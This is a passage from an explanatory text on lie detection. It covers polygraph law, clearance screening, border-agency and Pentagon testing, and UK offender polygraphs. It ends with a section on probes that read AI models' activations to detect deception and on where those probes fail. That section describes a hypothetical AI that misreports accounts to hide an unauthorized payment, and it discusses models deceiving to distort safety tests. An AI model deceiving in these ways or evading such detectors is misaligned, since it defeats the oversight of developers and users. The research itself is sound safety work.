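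If Dana failed or refused the test, the clinic could not fire her for that "without additional supporting evidence". This protection is limited because, under the U.S. Code's *Employee Polygraph Protection Act*, the additional evidence can be the same evidence that justified the test, or anything Dana says during the examination. The clinic could therefore fire her based on the evidence it had before the test and the failed result.

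Some private firms may also screen applicants, including certain armored car, alarm and guard companies, and firms that make, distribute or dispense controlled drugs. These firms may not reject an applicant solely because of a polygraph chart. The Act does not apply to federal, state or local governments as employers, and it lets the federal government test some contractors' staff in intelligence and counterintelligence work.

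The Act's ban probably also covers AI software that judges honesty from a person's voice or face, because the Act includes any similar device used for that purpose and its exceptions for private employers allow only the polygraph.

### Accuracy or bargaining power?

The Act's main distinction fits the evidence on accuracy. In 1983 the Office of Technology Assessment found meaningful evidence of the test's accuracy only in investigations of specific crimes. Five years later Congress let private employers use the test to investigate specific losses but barred most of them from using it for screening. Accuracy cannot explain the exemptions for employers such as armored car companies and the CIA, because general questions are no more accurate for their applicants than for anyone else's.

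Workers' weak bargaining power explains some of the other rules. Most employers may not ask workers to take a polygraph test, and workers cannot sign away their rights in an employment contract. These rules make sense if someone who needs a job cannot freely refuse. If error were the only problem, Congress could have required employers to disclose the error rates and let workers decide. The ban on degrading questions would be worth having even if the test were perfect. But bargaining power does not explain the government exemption either, since an applicant to the Border Patrol has no more of it than an applicant to a supermarket.

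Concern about the damage a bad employee could do explains the exemptions better. The private firms that may screen applicants protect money, drugs and dangerous facilities, and many government agencies protect secrets. But this concern doesn't fully explain the government exemption, which also covers employers such as a town library.

### Tests for security clearances

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets common rules for polygraph tests in clearance decisions. ODNI's *Security Executive Agent Directive 2* (2020) lets each agency head decide whether to use the polygraph and defines three kinds of examination.

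| Examination | What the questions cover |
|---|---|
| Counterintelligence scope | Espionage, sabotage, terrorism, leaks or removal of classified information, unreported foreign contacts, and damage to government systems |
| Expanded scope, often called full scope | All of the above, plus crime, drugs and false statements on security forms |
| Specific issue | One matter of concern, such as a suspected leak |

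The counterintelligence and full-scope examinations are screening tests. Agencies may give them to applicants and repeat them at regular or irregular intervals. The 2014 version of ODNI's *Security Executive Agent Directive 2* listed the CIA, the National Security Agency, the FBI, the Secret Service and the Navy's criminal investigators as users of the full-scope examination. A specific-issue examination can be a specific-incident test if the matter is narrow enough.

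ODNI's *Conduct of Polygraph Examinations for Personnel Security Vetting* also requires examiners in the intelligence agencies to explain what counts as a leak and which disclosures the law protects as whistleblowing. Leaks include passing or confirming classified information to anyone without clearance or a need to know, including journalists. These explanations make a general question about leaks less ambiguous, but an employee may still be unsure whether a particular colleague needed to know.

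ODNI's *Security Executive Agent Directive 4* (2017), which sets the standards for granting clearances, has a rule that Directive 2 lacks for people who fail the test but admit nothing. Officials may not take adverse action "solely on the basis of polygraph examination technical calls" (the examiner's readings of the chart) if they have no other information that matters to the decision.

This resembles the Energy Department's "not solely" rule and has the same weakness. The directive also requires officials to resolve "any doubt" in favor of national security, so a minor discovery after a failed test may be enough to refuse a clearance. The directive gives employees no rights they could enforce in court.

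### Why most border-agency applicants do not pass

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) employs more than 45,000 law enforcement officers and agents. A 2010 law requires it to give applicants for these jobs a polygraph test, though Congress later allowed waivers for some veterans. Most applicants answer questions about illegal drugs and serious crimes as well as national security.

The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, CBP's parent department, audited the program. *Most Complaints about CBP's Polygraph Program Are Ambiguous or Unfounded* (DHS OIG, 2018) gives the results for fiscal years 2013 to 2016. The numbers of people below are calculated from its percentages.

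| Result | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 28% | 9,200 |
| Failed | 41% | 13,500 |
| Made a disqualifying admission | 26% | 8,500 |
| Inconclusive | 5% | 1,600 |

The program cost about $72.3 million over those years, or roughly $2,200 per applicant. Formally, the polygraph is only one of several factors officials consider in judging an applicant's suitability. In practice, applicants who passed continued in the hiring process, while those who failed could try again after two years. The audit lists failures separately from disqualifying admissions, so thousands of people appear to have lost their chance of a job mainly because of their charts.

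The rule on technical calls may not help applicants to the border agency, because it applies to decisions about clearances and sensitive positions, and DHS OIG describes the agency's tests as screening for suitability. An applicant may therefore be denied a job because of a chart that would not, by itself, be enough to take away an employee's clearance.

A high failure rate does not reveal how many of these people were lying. Among applicants who either passed or failed, about 59% failed. If *p* is the share of them who were lying, then:

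share who fail = detection rate × p + false-positive rate × (1 − p)

Very different tests can produce the same failure rate. The rates in the first two columns below come from earlier examples based on the National Research Council's calculations, and the other columns follow from the formula.

| Detection rate | False-positive rate | Applicants who were lying | People who failed but were truthful |
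|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16% | 68% | 9%, or about 1,200 |
| 88% | 50% | 25% | 63%, or about 8,500 |

Many more applicants have used drugs than have spied, so the base rate is surely higher here than in a search for spies at a weapons laboratory. But nobody has measured it, and the audit cannot show which row is closer to the truth.

Other agencies pass more of their applicants than the border agency does. In an Associated Press report carried by The Durango Herald, the border agency's commissioner put its failure rate at about 65%, while eight other law enforcement agencies averaged 28%. *U.S. Customs and Border Protection* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, later found smaller but still large differences. The border agency's average pass rate was 25% in fiscal years 2015 to 2017 and between 28% and 40% in each later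 year. From 2018 to 2023, the Secret Service passed 36% of its applicants, the Drug Enforcement Administration 56% and the FBI 66%.

Agencies attract different applicants, use different procedures, and give the test at different stages of hiring, so these figures do not show that the border agency's examiners are worse. An agency that removes unsuitable people before the test will have a higher pass rate even if the test is identical.

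A change within the border agency is more informative. In April 2023 it began to give applicants for higher-grade jobs a test with only counterintelligence questions. Most of these jobs were in its Air and Marine branch. Other applicants still had to answer questions about drugs and crime. GAO reported these pass rates:

| Applicants | 2022 | 2023 | First half of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air and Marine | 31.1% | 53.8% | 65.0% |
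| Border Patrol agents | 27.1% | 32.8% | 35.0% |
| Officers at ports of entry | 28.0% | 35.5% | 38.4% |

The Air and Marine pass rate rose by about 34 percentage points, compared with 8 and 10 points for the other groups. The agency also relaxed its rule on past marijuana use in May 2023, which may have helped applicants in all three groups. But the much larger rise in the Air and Marine branch suggests that many earlier failures there came from the questions about drugs and crime. More applicants may have lied about those subjects, or the extra questions may have produced more false alarms.

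The inspector general's review of complaints does not settle this either. Of 157 complaints, 130 were too vague to check, 21 were untrue and 6 were true. Auditors checked specific allegations by listening to recordings of the examinations, which can show that an examiner was abusive but usually not whether the applicant was lying. The auditors also found that reviewers who were supposed to judge the charts independently could talk to each other or to the examiner before finishing. The agency changed its procedures in 2017 to require independent reviews.

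### Does a pass show that someone is safe?

The National Research Council's committee warned that officials who treat a pass as clearance may relax other precautions. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames, for example, passed the polygraph while spying for the Soviet Union, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *New DNI Guidance on Polygraph Testing Against Leaks*.

The Ames case shows that passing the test does not rule out spying. This is unsurprising, since at least two of the ten spies in the committee's example passed at each of the three cut-offs.

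One case cannot show how often this happens. Spies who pass and are later caught by other means become famous, while an applicant who confesses during the test may never get the job or appear in the news. Ames's pass also doesn't prove that his superiors trusted him more because of it. To establish that, an investigator would have to know which checks they would otherwise have made.

At the border agency, applicants who passed the polygraph still faced a background investigation. Of every 100 people who applied in 2016, about 13 reached the polygraph stage, which removed about 10 of them. The investigation then removed about one of the remaining three. These figures are rounded, but they suggest that later checks still mattered.

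Under the clearance rules in Directive 2, an agency must generally accept an earlier polygraph examination that contributed to a favorable decision at another agency, if it is of the right type and recent enough. This spares employees repeated tests, but a spy who mistakenly passed at one agency may not be tested again after moving to another.

### The agencies' reply

Supporters of screening reply that it has value beyond the chart. Applicants tell examiners things they left off their forms, and the prospect of a test may stop others from applying.

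The border agency's examiners obtained serious admissions, including one from an applicant who had been an accessory to murder. But many admissions came before the examiner had recorded anything. DHS OIG's *CBP Spends Millions Conducting Polygraph Examinations on Unsuitable Applicants* (2017) examined a sample of 380 applicants and found that 71 (19%) had made disqualifying admissions in the pretest interview. These admissions are not evidence that the charts were accurate. They may still be a benefit of the program, since some applicants probably confessed because they feared the machine would expose them.

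An internal study in 2015 recommended a separate security interview about three weeks before the polygraph, but the agency had not introduced one by August 2017. It had also completed tests on about 2,300 people after they made disqualifying admissions, at an estimated cost of $5.1 million. An earlier interview might have obtained many of the same admissions more cheaply.

Deterrence is harder to check because nobody counts the people who decide not to apply. Some may have committed crimes, and others may be honest but fear a false alarm. The border agency has often fallen short of its staffing targets, so losing honest applicants hurts it. Its officials and union representatives told GAO that the polygraph was one of the most significant challenges in hiring.

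### The Pentagon's search for leakers

In 2025 several US agencies turned to the polygraph to find employees who were talking to journalists. In March, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem promised more tests for this purpose, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). The Pentagon also began testing staff, but the White House soon stopped the tests temporarily after Patrick Weaver, an adviser to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, complained that he and his team might have to take one, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon plans widespread random polygraphs, NDAs to stanch leaks* (2025), a report from The Washington Post.

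By October 2025 Pentagon officials had drafted a much broader plan to introduce random polygraph tests in the defense secretary's office and the Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior military officer. More than 5,000 people work in the two organizations, and the drafts set no upper limit on the rank of those tested. Nobody had signed the plan when it was reported.

Mark Zaid, a lawyer who has represented whistleblowers, saw the plan as an attempt to enforce loyalty and intimidate staff, not to counter foreign spying. A former senior defense official thought there might be "some goodness" in it, but also called the measures "scare tactics". Even an inaccurate test can frighten employees, but they may then avoid lawful conversations with journalists too.

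In August 2026 investigators gave polygraph tests to about 50 members of the Joint Staff, including military officers and civilians. The New York Times reported the tests on September 4, according to Loving (2026) in *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests*. The investigators were looking for the sources of stories about the war with Iran, including reports that it had caused a munitions shortage. Some of the military's highest-ranking officials took the test, according to CBS News' *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information*.

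The Joint Staff tests fall between screening and a test about a well-defined incident. Unlike routine screening, they began with known events, because journalists had published the information. But there were several leaks, possibly from different people, and investigators tested dozens of staff. According to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon issues polygraph tests in hunt for leakers of munition shortages*, investigators asked about giving journalists information on munitions and also about disclosing classified information to the press. The first question is fairly specific, but the second could draw a reaction from someone thinking about an unrelated conversation years earlier.

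The next table compares these tests with the October plan and Dana's case. It assumes a detection rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 16% throughout. The base rates are also assumptions, since nobody outside the investigation knows how many leakers there were or whether any of them took the test.

| | October 2025 plan | Joint Staff tests | Dana's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known event | None | Several published leaks | One theft |
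| People tested | Randomly chosen staff | About 50 staff | One suspect |
| Assumed base rate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 2 |
| Chance that someone who fails is guilty | 0.5% | 9% | 83% |

With one leaker among the 50, about eight innocent people would fail, and the leaker would have a 20% chance of passing. The October plan might do better than the table suggests, because leaking to journalists is probably more common than spying. But even if one employee in 20 had leaked, someone who failed would have only a 21% chance of being a leaker.

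In *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers* (September 2026), Brian O'Neill, who worked for the CIA for 27 years, warned that polygraph results can seem more certain than they are and called the tests "more theater than fact". That is too sweeping for a test about one well-defined event, which the evidence shows does better than guessing. Investigators could move closer to such a test by first using phone records, access logs or other evidence to identify a few suspects, then asking each about one document and one reporter.

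## Admissions, deterrence and offender supervision

The main argument for keeping the polygraph despite its errors is that it changes what people say and do. The argument has three premises:

1. People who face a test believe that the machine will probably expose a lie.
2. Because they believe this, some admit things they would otherwise hide, and others avoid misconduct that a test might reveal.
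3. These effects are worth having, however accurate the charts are.

The National Research Council's 2003 review partly agreed. It concluded that polygraph screening probably had some utility of this kind, but it found only anecdotes and indirect evidence. According to the review, people must believe both that a liar is likely to be caught and that being judged deceptive will have serious consequences. Any technique people see this way should produce admissions, "whether or not it is valid".

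Much of the later evidence comes from England and Wales, where some people released from prison must take polygraph tests. Researchers have compared these people with similar people who took no tests.

### The bogus pipeline

A bogus pipeline is a machine that people believe can detect lies, though it measures nothing. If people admit more when attached to it than in an ordinary interview, its readings cannot be the reason. Polygraph examiners also try to create this belief, as Dana's examiner did with the number demonstration.

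The National Research Council found no evidence that people confess more readily when tested with a real polygraph than with a bogus pipeline, an inert machine they believe can detect lies. This does not prove that the two are equally effective. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to a real polygraph, an inert one, or an equally long interview with no machine. Comparing the first two groups would show whether the polygraph's measurements produce extra admissions, and comparing the last two would show whether belief in the machine does.

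*An Evaluation of Mandatory Polygraph Testing for Sexual Offenders in the UK* (Gannon, Wood and colleagues, 2014) describes a small English experiment on deterrence. The psychiatrist Don Grubin and others divided 50 sexual offenders into two groups, telling one to expect a polygraph test in three months and the other to expect a "behavior review". If the prospect of a test deterred people, the first group should have behaved better. But 78% of the offenders tested failed, and they disclosed an average of 2.45 risky behaviors each. The researchers then dropped the two-group design and told everyone to expect another test in six months.

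Only 21 of the original 50 took the second test, and 71% of them passed. Taking a real test may have deterred them when a warning had not. But the study was voluntary, so those who were still misbehaving may have dropped out.

### Compulsory tests after prison

Many prisoners in England and Wales serve the last part of their sentence in the community, "on license". They must obey conditions, such as avoiding contact with children, and officials can recall them to prison if they do not. The *Offender Management Act 2007* allows the government to add polygraph tests to the conditions for adults sentenced to at least 12 months for a sexual offense. The tests are meant to check whether people are obeying their other conditions and to help officials manage their release.

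The government tried the policy in the Midlands from 2009 and extended it to the whole of England and Wales in 2014. Parliament then widened it in stages:

- The *Counter-Terrorism and Sentencing Act 2021* added people convicted of terrorist offenses. There was no pilot for this group.
- The Domestic Abuse Act 2021 added domestic abusers, but only in certain areas and for a limited period. The *Offender Management Act 2007* still carried that limit in November 2026.
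- *Extension of polygraph condition to certain offenders*, a section of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, added murderers who, in the government's view, pose a risk of committing a sexual offense. It also covers people who have finished a sentence for a sexual offense but are still serving another that ran alongside it. Under the earlier rules, their tests had to stop.

An examiner might ask whether the person has been alone with anyone under 18 since the last test. As in a screening test, there is no known event to investigate. But the question concerns a specific act and period, so it is less ambiguous than asking whether someone has ever leaked secrets.

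*Polygraph Examinations* (2021), the rulebook of HM Prison and Probation Service (HMPPS), sets out what can happen next. This table follows the version reissued in January 2026.

| What happens | What can follow |
|---|---|
| The person passes | Another test in about six months; several passes may help to lower the person's assessed risk |
| The person fails but admits nothing | Another test in about three months; the probation officer must consider further checks |
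| The result is inconclusive | Another test within four weeks |
| The person admits breaking a condition or behaving dangerously | A warning, new conditions or recall to prison |
| The person refuses, stays away or uses countermeasures | Action for breaking the polygraph condition, including recall |

A polygraph result alone cannot justify recall. The *Offender Management Act 2007* also bars prosecutors from using anything the person tested says during the session, or their bodily reactions, in criminal proceedings against them. This is more protective than the American rules that would generally let a prosecutor use Dana's admission.

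The protection has limits. If a man admits to owning a secret phone, prosecutors cannot use the admission, but the probation service can pass it to the police, who may look for the phone and build a case on what they find. The admission can also lead to his recall to prison without a new conviction, because recall is not a criminal trial. The Parole Board, which decides whether some prisoners can be released, may ask for the polygraph report too.

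### More disclosures, but from what?

Gannon and colleagues evaluated the Midlands pilot by comparing 332 sexual offenders who had to take the test with 303 in seven areas of northern England who did not. The groups were similar in age, type of offense and assessed risk, but assignment was not random. Over 21 months, the researchers telephoned each person's probation officer every three months and asked about new disclosures that affected the person's risk, supervision or treatment.

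| | Tested | Not tested |
|---|---|---|
| Made at least one relevant disclosure | 76.5% | 51.2% |
| Average disclosures per person | 2.60 | 1.25 |
| Average disclosures in ordinary supervision | 1.07 | 1.25 |
| Average time in the community | 343 days | 272 days |
| Recalled to prison | 70 (21%) | 42 (14%) |

Tested offenders had spent longer in the community, but they still made more disclosures after the researchers adjusted for this. The extra disclosures came almost entirely from the polygraph sessions. In ordinary supervision, the tested group was no more open than the comparison group, so there was no sign that the prospect of a test made people more honest with their probation officers.

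About 64% of the disclosures in polygraph sessions came in the interview before the test, so they cannot have depended on that day's chart. Gannon and colleagues concluded that knowing they are about to be tested encourages people to disclose.

The polygraph plausibly prompted the extra disclosures, but the interview may have prompted some of them too. The tested offenders had an extra session with a trained examiner who asked about their license conditions, and the comparison group had no equivalent. The researchers acknowledged this but thought the polygraph would still have led to more disclosures, because so many came just before the test. Offenders could have disclosed at that point because they feared the machine or because they were being questioned in detail, and the timing does not show which. The study therefore shows that a program of polygraph sessions produced more disclosures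 than ordinary supervision, but not how much the polygraph contributed.

The data collection may also have inflated the difference, because probation officers in the pilot knew what the study was for and may have tried harder to report disclosures. An earlier voluntary pilot, with a weaker design, found that the odds of a disclosure were 14 times higher in the tested group, compared with 3.1 times higher in the 2014 study.

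Tested offenders' disclosures were no more serious on average than those of the other group. An argument with a partner counted as low in seriousness, and contact with a victim as very high. But tested offenders made disclosures in 572 sessions, compared with 320 in the other group, so officials probably learned of a larger number of serious matters from them.

Probation officers attributed 22 of the 70 recalls in the tested group to the polygraph. Without those, the recall rate would have been 14.5%, close to the comparison group's 13.9%, so the program seems to have sent more people back to prison. The additional recalls may have protected the public, but the study did not measure whether they prevented any offenses.

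### Did fewer people reoffend?

In *Why polygraph testing does not consistently lead to reduced recidivism* (2021), Elvin, Little and colleagues reviewed nine North American studies of polygraph testing and found no consistent reduction in reoffending. In one early study, 31% of tested people returned to prison within two years, compared with 74% of those not tested. But the tested group had agreed to polygraph tests to avoid prison, and only five of its 35 members had committed sexual offenses.

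The best-matched comparison followed two groups of 104 men in Vermont for five years.

| Outcome within five years | Tested | Not tested |
|---|---|---|
| New sexual offense | 6% | 7% |
| New violent, non-sexual offense | 3% | 12% |
| Any new offense | 39% | 35% |
| Recalled to prison | 48% | 39% |

Only the difference in violent offenses was statistically significant, and it was based on three cases in one group and 12 in the other. The men took a test only about once every 22 months, instead of the recommended six. More frequent testing might have had a larger effect.

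The study was also too small to detect a plausible effect on sexual offenses. If 7% of untested people commit a new sexual offense, and testing cuts this to 3.5%, the usual formula gives the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.07 × 0.93 + 0.035 × 0.965) / (0.07 − 0.035)² ≈ 630

The Vermont study had about a sixth of that number, so its result does not show that testing fails to prevent sexual offenses. It also provides no evidence that testing works.

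Recorded offenses should fall if testing deters people, but they may rise if it helps officials discover offenses. A program that did both might therefore appear to have no effect. This is a reason to be cautious about the flat results, but it does not make them evidence of success. Elvin and colleagues endorse the criticism that supporters cannot claim deterrence from data that show only better surveillance.

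Officials who know more about offenders will not necessarily prevent more crime, because some disclosures have little to do with future risk. American programs, for example, often use the polygraph to extract a full sexual history, but several studies have found no overall link between denying past offenses and committing new ones. Disclosures are more likely to prevent crime if they concern current behavior and a probation officer acts on them. The English approach is closer to this.

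### The later evaluations

Tests of terrorist offenders produced a similar pattern. *The use and operation of counter-terrorism polygraph examinations* (Keeton, Gerasimov and Pearce, 2023), written for the Ministry of Justice, covers the first two years of testing. Thirty-nine people took 88 tests. They failed 31 (35%) and made disclosures in 63 (72%), mostly about risky behavior. Officials recorded no formal action after 41 of those 63 tests, but disclosures led to three recalls.

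Staff considered the test useful for managing risk. Eight of the people subject to testing answered a survey, and most said it had not changed how honest they were or how well they obeyed their conditions. Neither the staff's opinions nor so few survey answers can settle whether testing helped, and some respondents may have had reasons to play down its influence. There was no comparison group, and Keeton and colleagues said they had too few cases to measure the policy's effect. HMPPS nevertheless cites the review as finding that the extra information helped to manage risk.

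Police forces have also tested people convicted or suspected of sexual offenses, sometimes voluntarily. In *An Evaluation of Polygraph Testing by Police*, Wood, Alleyne and colleagues found that people who were tested revealed more about their risk than those who were not. But Elvin and colleagues report that convicted offenders in the study said the polygraph had little effect on their behavior. Michelle Skeer, a senior police officer, said in The Psychologist's *Revealing info on polygraphs* that the evaluation recommended mandatory tests as the most effective way for police to monitor convicted sex offenders. She said police would consider the research carefully because this would require a change in the law. The evidence on disclosures supports using the tests for monitoring, but it does not establish that they prevent offenses.

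The domestic abuse pilot began in July 2021 as a randomized trial with an independent evaluator, according to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Domestic Abuse*. Ministers promised to give the evaluation to Parliament and use it to decide whether to extend testing nationwide. Random assignment removes the main weakness of the earlier comparisons, although a trial can still be too small to detect a change in reoffending. A trial also cannot separate the effect of the machine from that of the interview unless the comparison group has a similar interview.

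### Truthful people who fail

If 30 of 100 people on license are hiding a breach, and the test has the 80% detection rate and 16% false-positive rate used in earlier examples, 24 of those hiding a breach will fail, along with about 11 who are telling the truth. A failed test is far more informative here than in a search for spies, because a larger share of the people tested are hiding something, but about a third of those who fail are truthful.

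These 11 people cannot be sent back to prison on the chart alone, but they face an earlier retest and probably closer supervision. They also have a reason to admit to something, because the examiner tells them they have failed. HMPPS expects that people may then make disclosures that "explain their polygraph examination result". A truthful person may exaggerate a minor lapse, or invent one, to satisfy the examiner. An official who counts every disclosure as a success will include these exaggerated and invented ones. Gannon and colleagues said that little was known about false confessions in this setting.

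Recordings could help settle disputes about what a person admitted and how hard the examiner pressed them. But under the January 2026 rules, examiners must normally delete the recording within a month of the test, once the report is complete. If someone later challenges a reported admission, the examiner's written account may be the only record left.

Supporters can reply that probation officers should check an admission before acting on it, and that a true admission is valuable even if it followed a wrong test result. This reply is strongest for admissions that officials can verify, such as an unreported phone or a new relationship, and much weaker for thoughts and fantasies, which nobody else can check.

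### When officials believe the test too

In practice, officials also rely on the test results, which weakens the third premise, that the benefits do not depend on accuracy. Gannon and colleagues asked probation officers how the outcome of a test had been useful. After a first test, the most common answer, given by 41%, was that it made them confident that the offender was obeying the license conditions. A "pass" on a bogus pipeline would not justify that confidence, even though the procedure could produce admissions.

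In the example of 100 people, six of the 65 who pass are hiding a breach, so a pass lowers the chance of a hidden breach from 30% to about 9%. If the test couldn't tell liars from truthful people, the chance would stay at 30%. A probation officer therefore needs to know how accurate the test is before taking reassurance from a pass. The argument from utility can justify listening to what people admit, but it can't justify relaxing supervision because someone passed.

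The more examinees trust the polygraph, the better it should work as a deterrent, but officials who trust it too much may miss the people who beat it. The National Research Council pointed out that in security agencies the two groups often overlap, since officials take the test themselves. In probation the groups are separate, but anyone can read the published research on the polygraph. An offender who lies and passes may also conclude that he can safely reoffend.

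### Can the effect survive honesty?

The National Research Council expected evidence against the polygraph's validity to make it less useful in the long run. If so, an agency that depends on people believing in the test has a reason to discourage research or exaggerate the test's accuracy. The British rulebook already overstates the evidence by describing a failed test as an indication that the person "has not been telling the truth", although truthful people also fail.

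The English rules may also weaken the incentive to confess. Failing the test cannot by itself send an offender back to prison, but an admission can. An offender who knows this and has seriously broken his license conditions may be safest staying silent, unless he expects investigators to find the breach anyway. Someone with a minor lapse risks less by admitting it. The rule against recall for a failed test alone is still worth keeping, because without it truthful people who failed would be sent back to prison.

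Supporters can reasonably answer the charge that the whole practice depends on a bluff by pointing out that the polygraph does much better than chance in experiments on specific incidents. An examiner could truthfully say that the test catches many liars but makes mistakes, and that warning might be enough. Drivers slow down for speed cameras even when they know the cameras don't catch everyone. Researchers could test whether an honest warning would produce as many admissions by varying what they tell people beforehand.

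Supporters can also argue that the state may impose more on a convicted person still serving a sentence than on a job applicant, especially when children are at risk. This justifies some intrusion, including compulsory interviews about license conditions. It is a weaker justification for misleading people about the test, because they risk prison if they refuse it and because supervision depends partly on trust. Elvin and colleagues suggest that polygraph tests may damage that trust. They cite a 2019 meta-analysis in which treatment programs that used the polygraph reduced reoffending less than programs that did not, though other differences between the programs may explain the result.

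## How lie detectors that read an AI model's internal activity work and how well they do

A polygraph examiner must infer what caused a few measurements taken from the surface of the body. Researchers who run an AI model on their own computers can record every number it computes while producing an answer, as often as they like. Since 2023, they have used these recordings to build lie detectors. In some tests the detectors separate lies from honest answers almost perfectly, and in others they do worse than guessing.

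### What a language model computes

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, then train it further to answer questions as a helpful assistant. The program splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, often several thousand long. It passes these lists through a series of layers, and each layer changes the numbers, partly based on the earlier tokens. Google's Gemma 2 27B, for example, has 46 layers and 27 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. After the last layer, the program calculates a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again.

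The numbers in between are the model's activations. The next token depends on them, so they must hold information about the text so far, such as its language, topic and instructions.

Developers can put instructions in a system prompt, which comes before the conversation. Many newer models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Anyone who can see this reasoning can check it for signs of deception, but it does not always reflect how the model reached its answer. Internal lie detectors use the model's activations instead of its written reasoning.

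### Building a probe

Most internal lie detectors are linear probes, which researchers build in five steps:

1. They collect answers with known labels, for example by asking factual questions with an instruction either to be honest or to lie.
2. They choose a layer and record the activations there for some of the tokens in each answer.
3. They fit a direction. A computer searches for the set of weights, one for each number in the list, that best separates the deceptive answers from the honest ones.
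4. They use the weights to score new answers.
5. They set a threshold. A common method is to score a batch of ordinary answers and choose the value that only 1% of them exceed.

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, give the standard formula, where *h* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights and *b* a constant:

P(deceptive | h) = σ(w · h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

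The product w · h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. The function σ turns any such sum into a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose a model had only two activations. Honest answers average (1, 2), deceptive answers average (3, 1), and the fitting gives w = (2, −1) and b = −2.5. A new answer has the activations (2.5, 1):

w · h + b = (2 × 2.5) − (1 × 1) − 2.5 = 1.5, and σ(1.5) ≈ 0.82

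An answer at (1.5, 2) would get a total of −1.5 and a score of about 0.18. If 1% of ordinary answers score above 0.9, the threshold is 0.9 and the probe flags neither answer.

The score of 0.82 can be read as an 82% chance that this answer is deceptive only if about half of all answers are deceptive, as in a typical training set. If only one answer in 1,000 is deceptive in practice, then by Bayes' rule the same score corresponds to a chance of about 0.45%.

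The fitting uses whatever difference best separates the two sets of examples, without any definition of deception. If the deceptive answers are also longer, the probe may partly measure length.

### Mistakes, lies and strategic deception

Suppose the veterinary clinic uses an AI model to keep its accounts. The cash box is $900 short, but the model reports that it balances.

| Term | Meaning | Why the model reports that the cash box balances |
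|---|---|---|
| False statement | The statement is untrue | It misread a receipt |
| Lie | The statement contradicts what the model represents as true | It recorded the shortfall, but its instructions are to reassure the owner |
| Strategic deception | The model tries to cause a false belief in order to bring something about | It made an unauthorized payment, and the report keeps the owner from canceling it |

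The definition of strategic deception follows *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), by Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind. They consider strategic deception the most important kind to detect, because a model trying to mislead its developers could also distort the results of ordinary safety tests. A model can deceive strategically without lying, since true statements can also mislead.

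Researchers often say that a model "believes" what it represents as true. In practice, they usually mean that it consistently gives the same answer when nothing in the conversation pushes it toward another. Using the word this way does not settle whether models have beliefs in the human sense.

### From true statements to the intention to deceive

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained classifiers on a model's activations to separate true statements from false ones. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that Levinstein and Herrmann later showed that these classifiers misjudged even the negations of statements in their training data. This failure suggests that the classifiers had not learned to recognize truth.

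Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried in 2025 to detect the intention to deceive. They gave a model the same factual statements under two instructions, one to pretend to be an honest person and the other to pretend to be a deceptive one. Natarajan and colleagues explain that the researchers ignored the last five tokens of each statement. The remaining words, such as "The blue whale is the", could begin either a true sentence or a false one, so the probe had to learn from the effect of the instruction. The researchers then tested the probe on situations in which the model deceived without being told to, such as insider trading, according to *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026).

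The probe's accuracy index, usually called AUC or AUROC in AI papers, was above 0.96 on several of these tests. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported a detection rate of at least 96% with a false-positive rate of 1%. However, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found that the published code had set the threshold from the scores of single tokens instead of whole answers. When they corrected this, the detection rate on a role-play test fell from 96% to 73.2%. The accuracy index did not change because it does not depend on the threshold, but anyone who uses a probe has to choose one. Later work found that such probes often flag harmless fiction.

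In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) studied how detection depends on model size. They had six models write arguments for right and wrong answers to exam questions, and trained probes to tell the two apart. The probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters. They were right 70–80% of the time on models with at least 7 billion, and more than 90% of the time on a 7-billion-parameter model trained to reason. They worked best when reading activity about two-thirds of the way through a model's layers.

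The researchers then removed the direction that a probe had found and trained a new probe on what was left. In the larger models, they could repeat this dozens of times before accuracy fell to chance. The "lie signal" in these models therefore seems to be spread over many directions. Boxo and colleagues also doubted that their examples were true deception, because the models argued for wrong answers only when told to.

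### Why success on one kind of lie may not carry over

Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues built Liars' Bench (2025) to test detectors on several kinds of lie. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes one setting, in which a user states a harmful purpose and then asks a question, and the model falsely claims not to know the answer. In other settings, researchers instruct a model to convince the user of something false about itself, or train it to keep the user's gender secret. Cooney and colleagues report that existing detectors were close to chance in many of the settings.

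Moustafa and colleagues studied the problem further in four of these settings. They trained probes on 1,000 examples from a separate collection of invented, exaggerated and incomplete answers. The table gives the accuracy index of their standard linear probe on Mistral Small 3.1, a 24-billion-parameter model.

| What the model lies about | Early layer | Deeper layer | Probe trained on this kind of lie |
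|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, on instruction | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| The user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The correct answer to a dangerous question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows a dangerous answer | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

An index of 0.13 means that in 87% of pairs the probe scored the honest answer as more deceptive than the lie. The original benchmark had a similar result, 0.12, for a different model. Reversing the probe's scores would make it fairly accurate here but would ruin the results in the first row, so the user would have to know beforehand which kind of lie to expect.

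For the last column, the researchers trained a probe on half the examples of each kind and tested it on the other half. The probe read the activations after a follow-up question about deception, so its scores are not exactly comparable with those in the other columns. The high scores show that the activations differed between honest and deceptive answers of the same kind, but that difference may not have been deception, since a probe trained this way can use any regular difference within the set.

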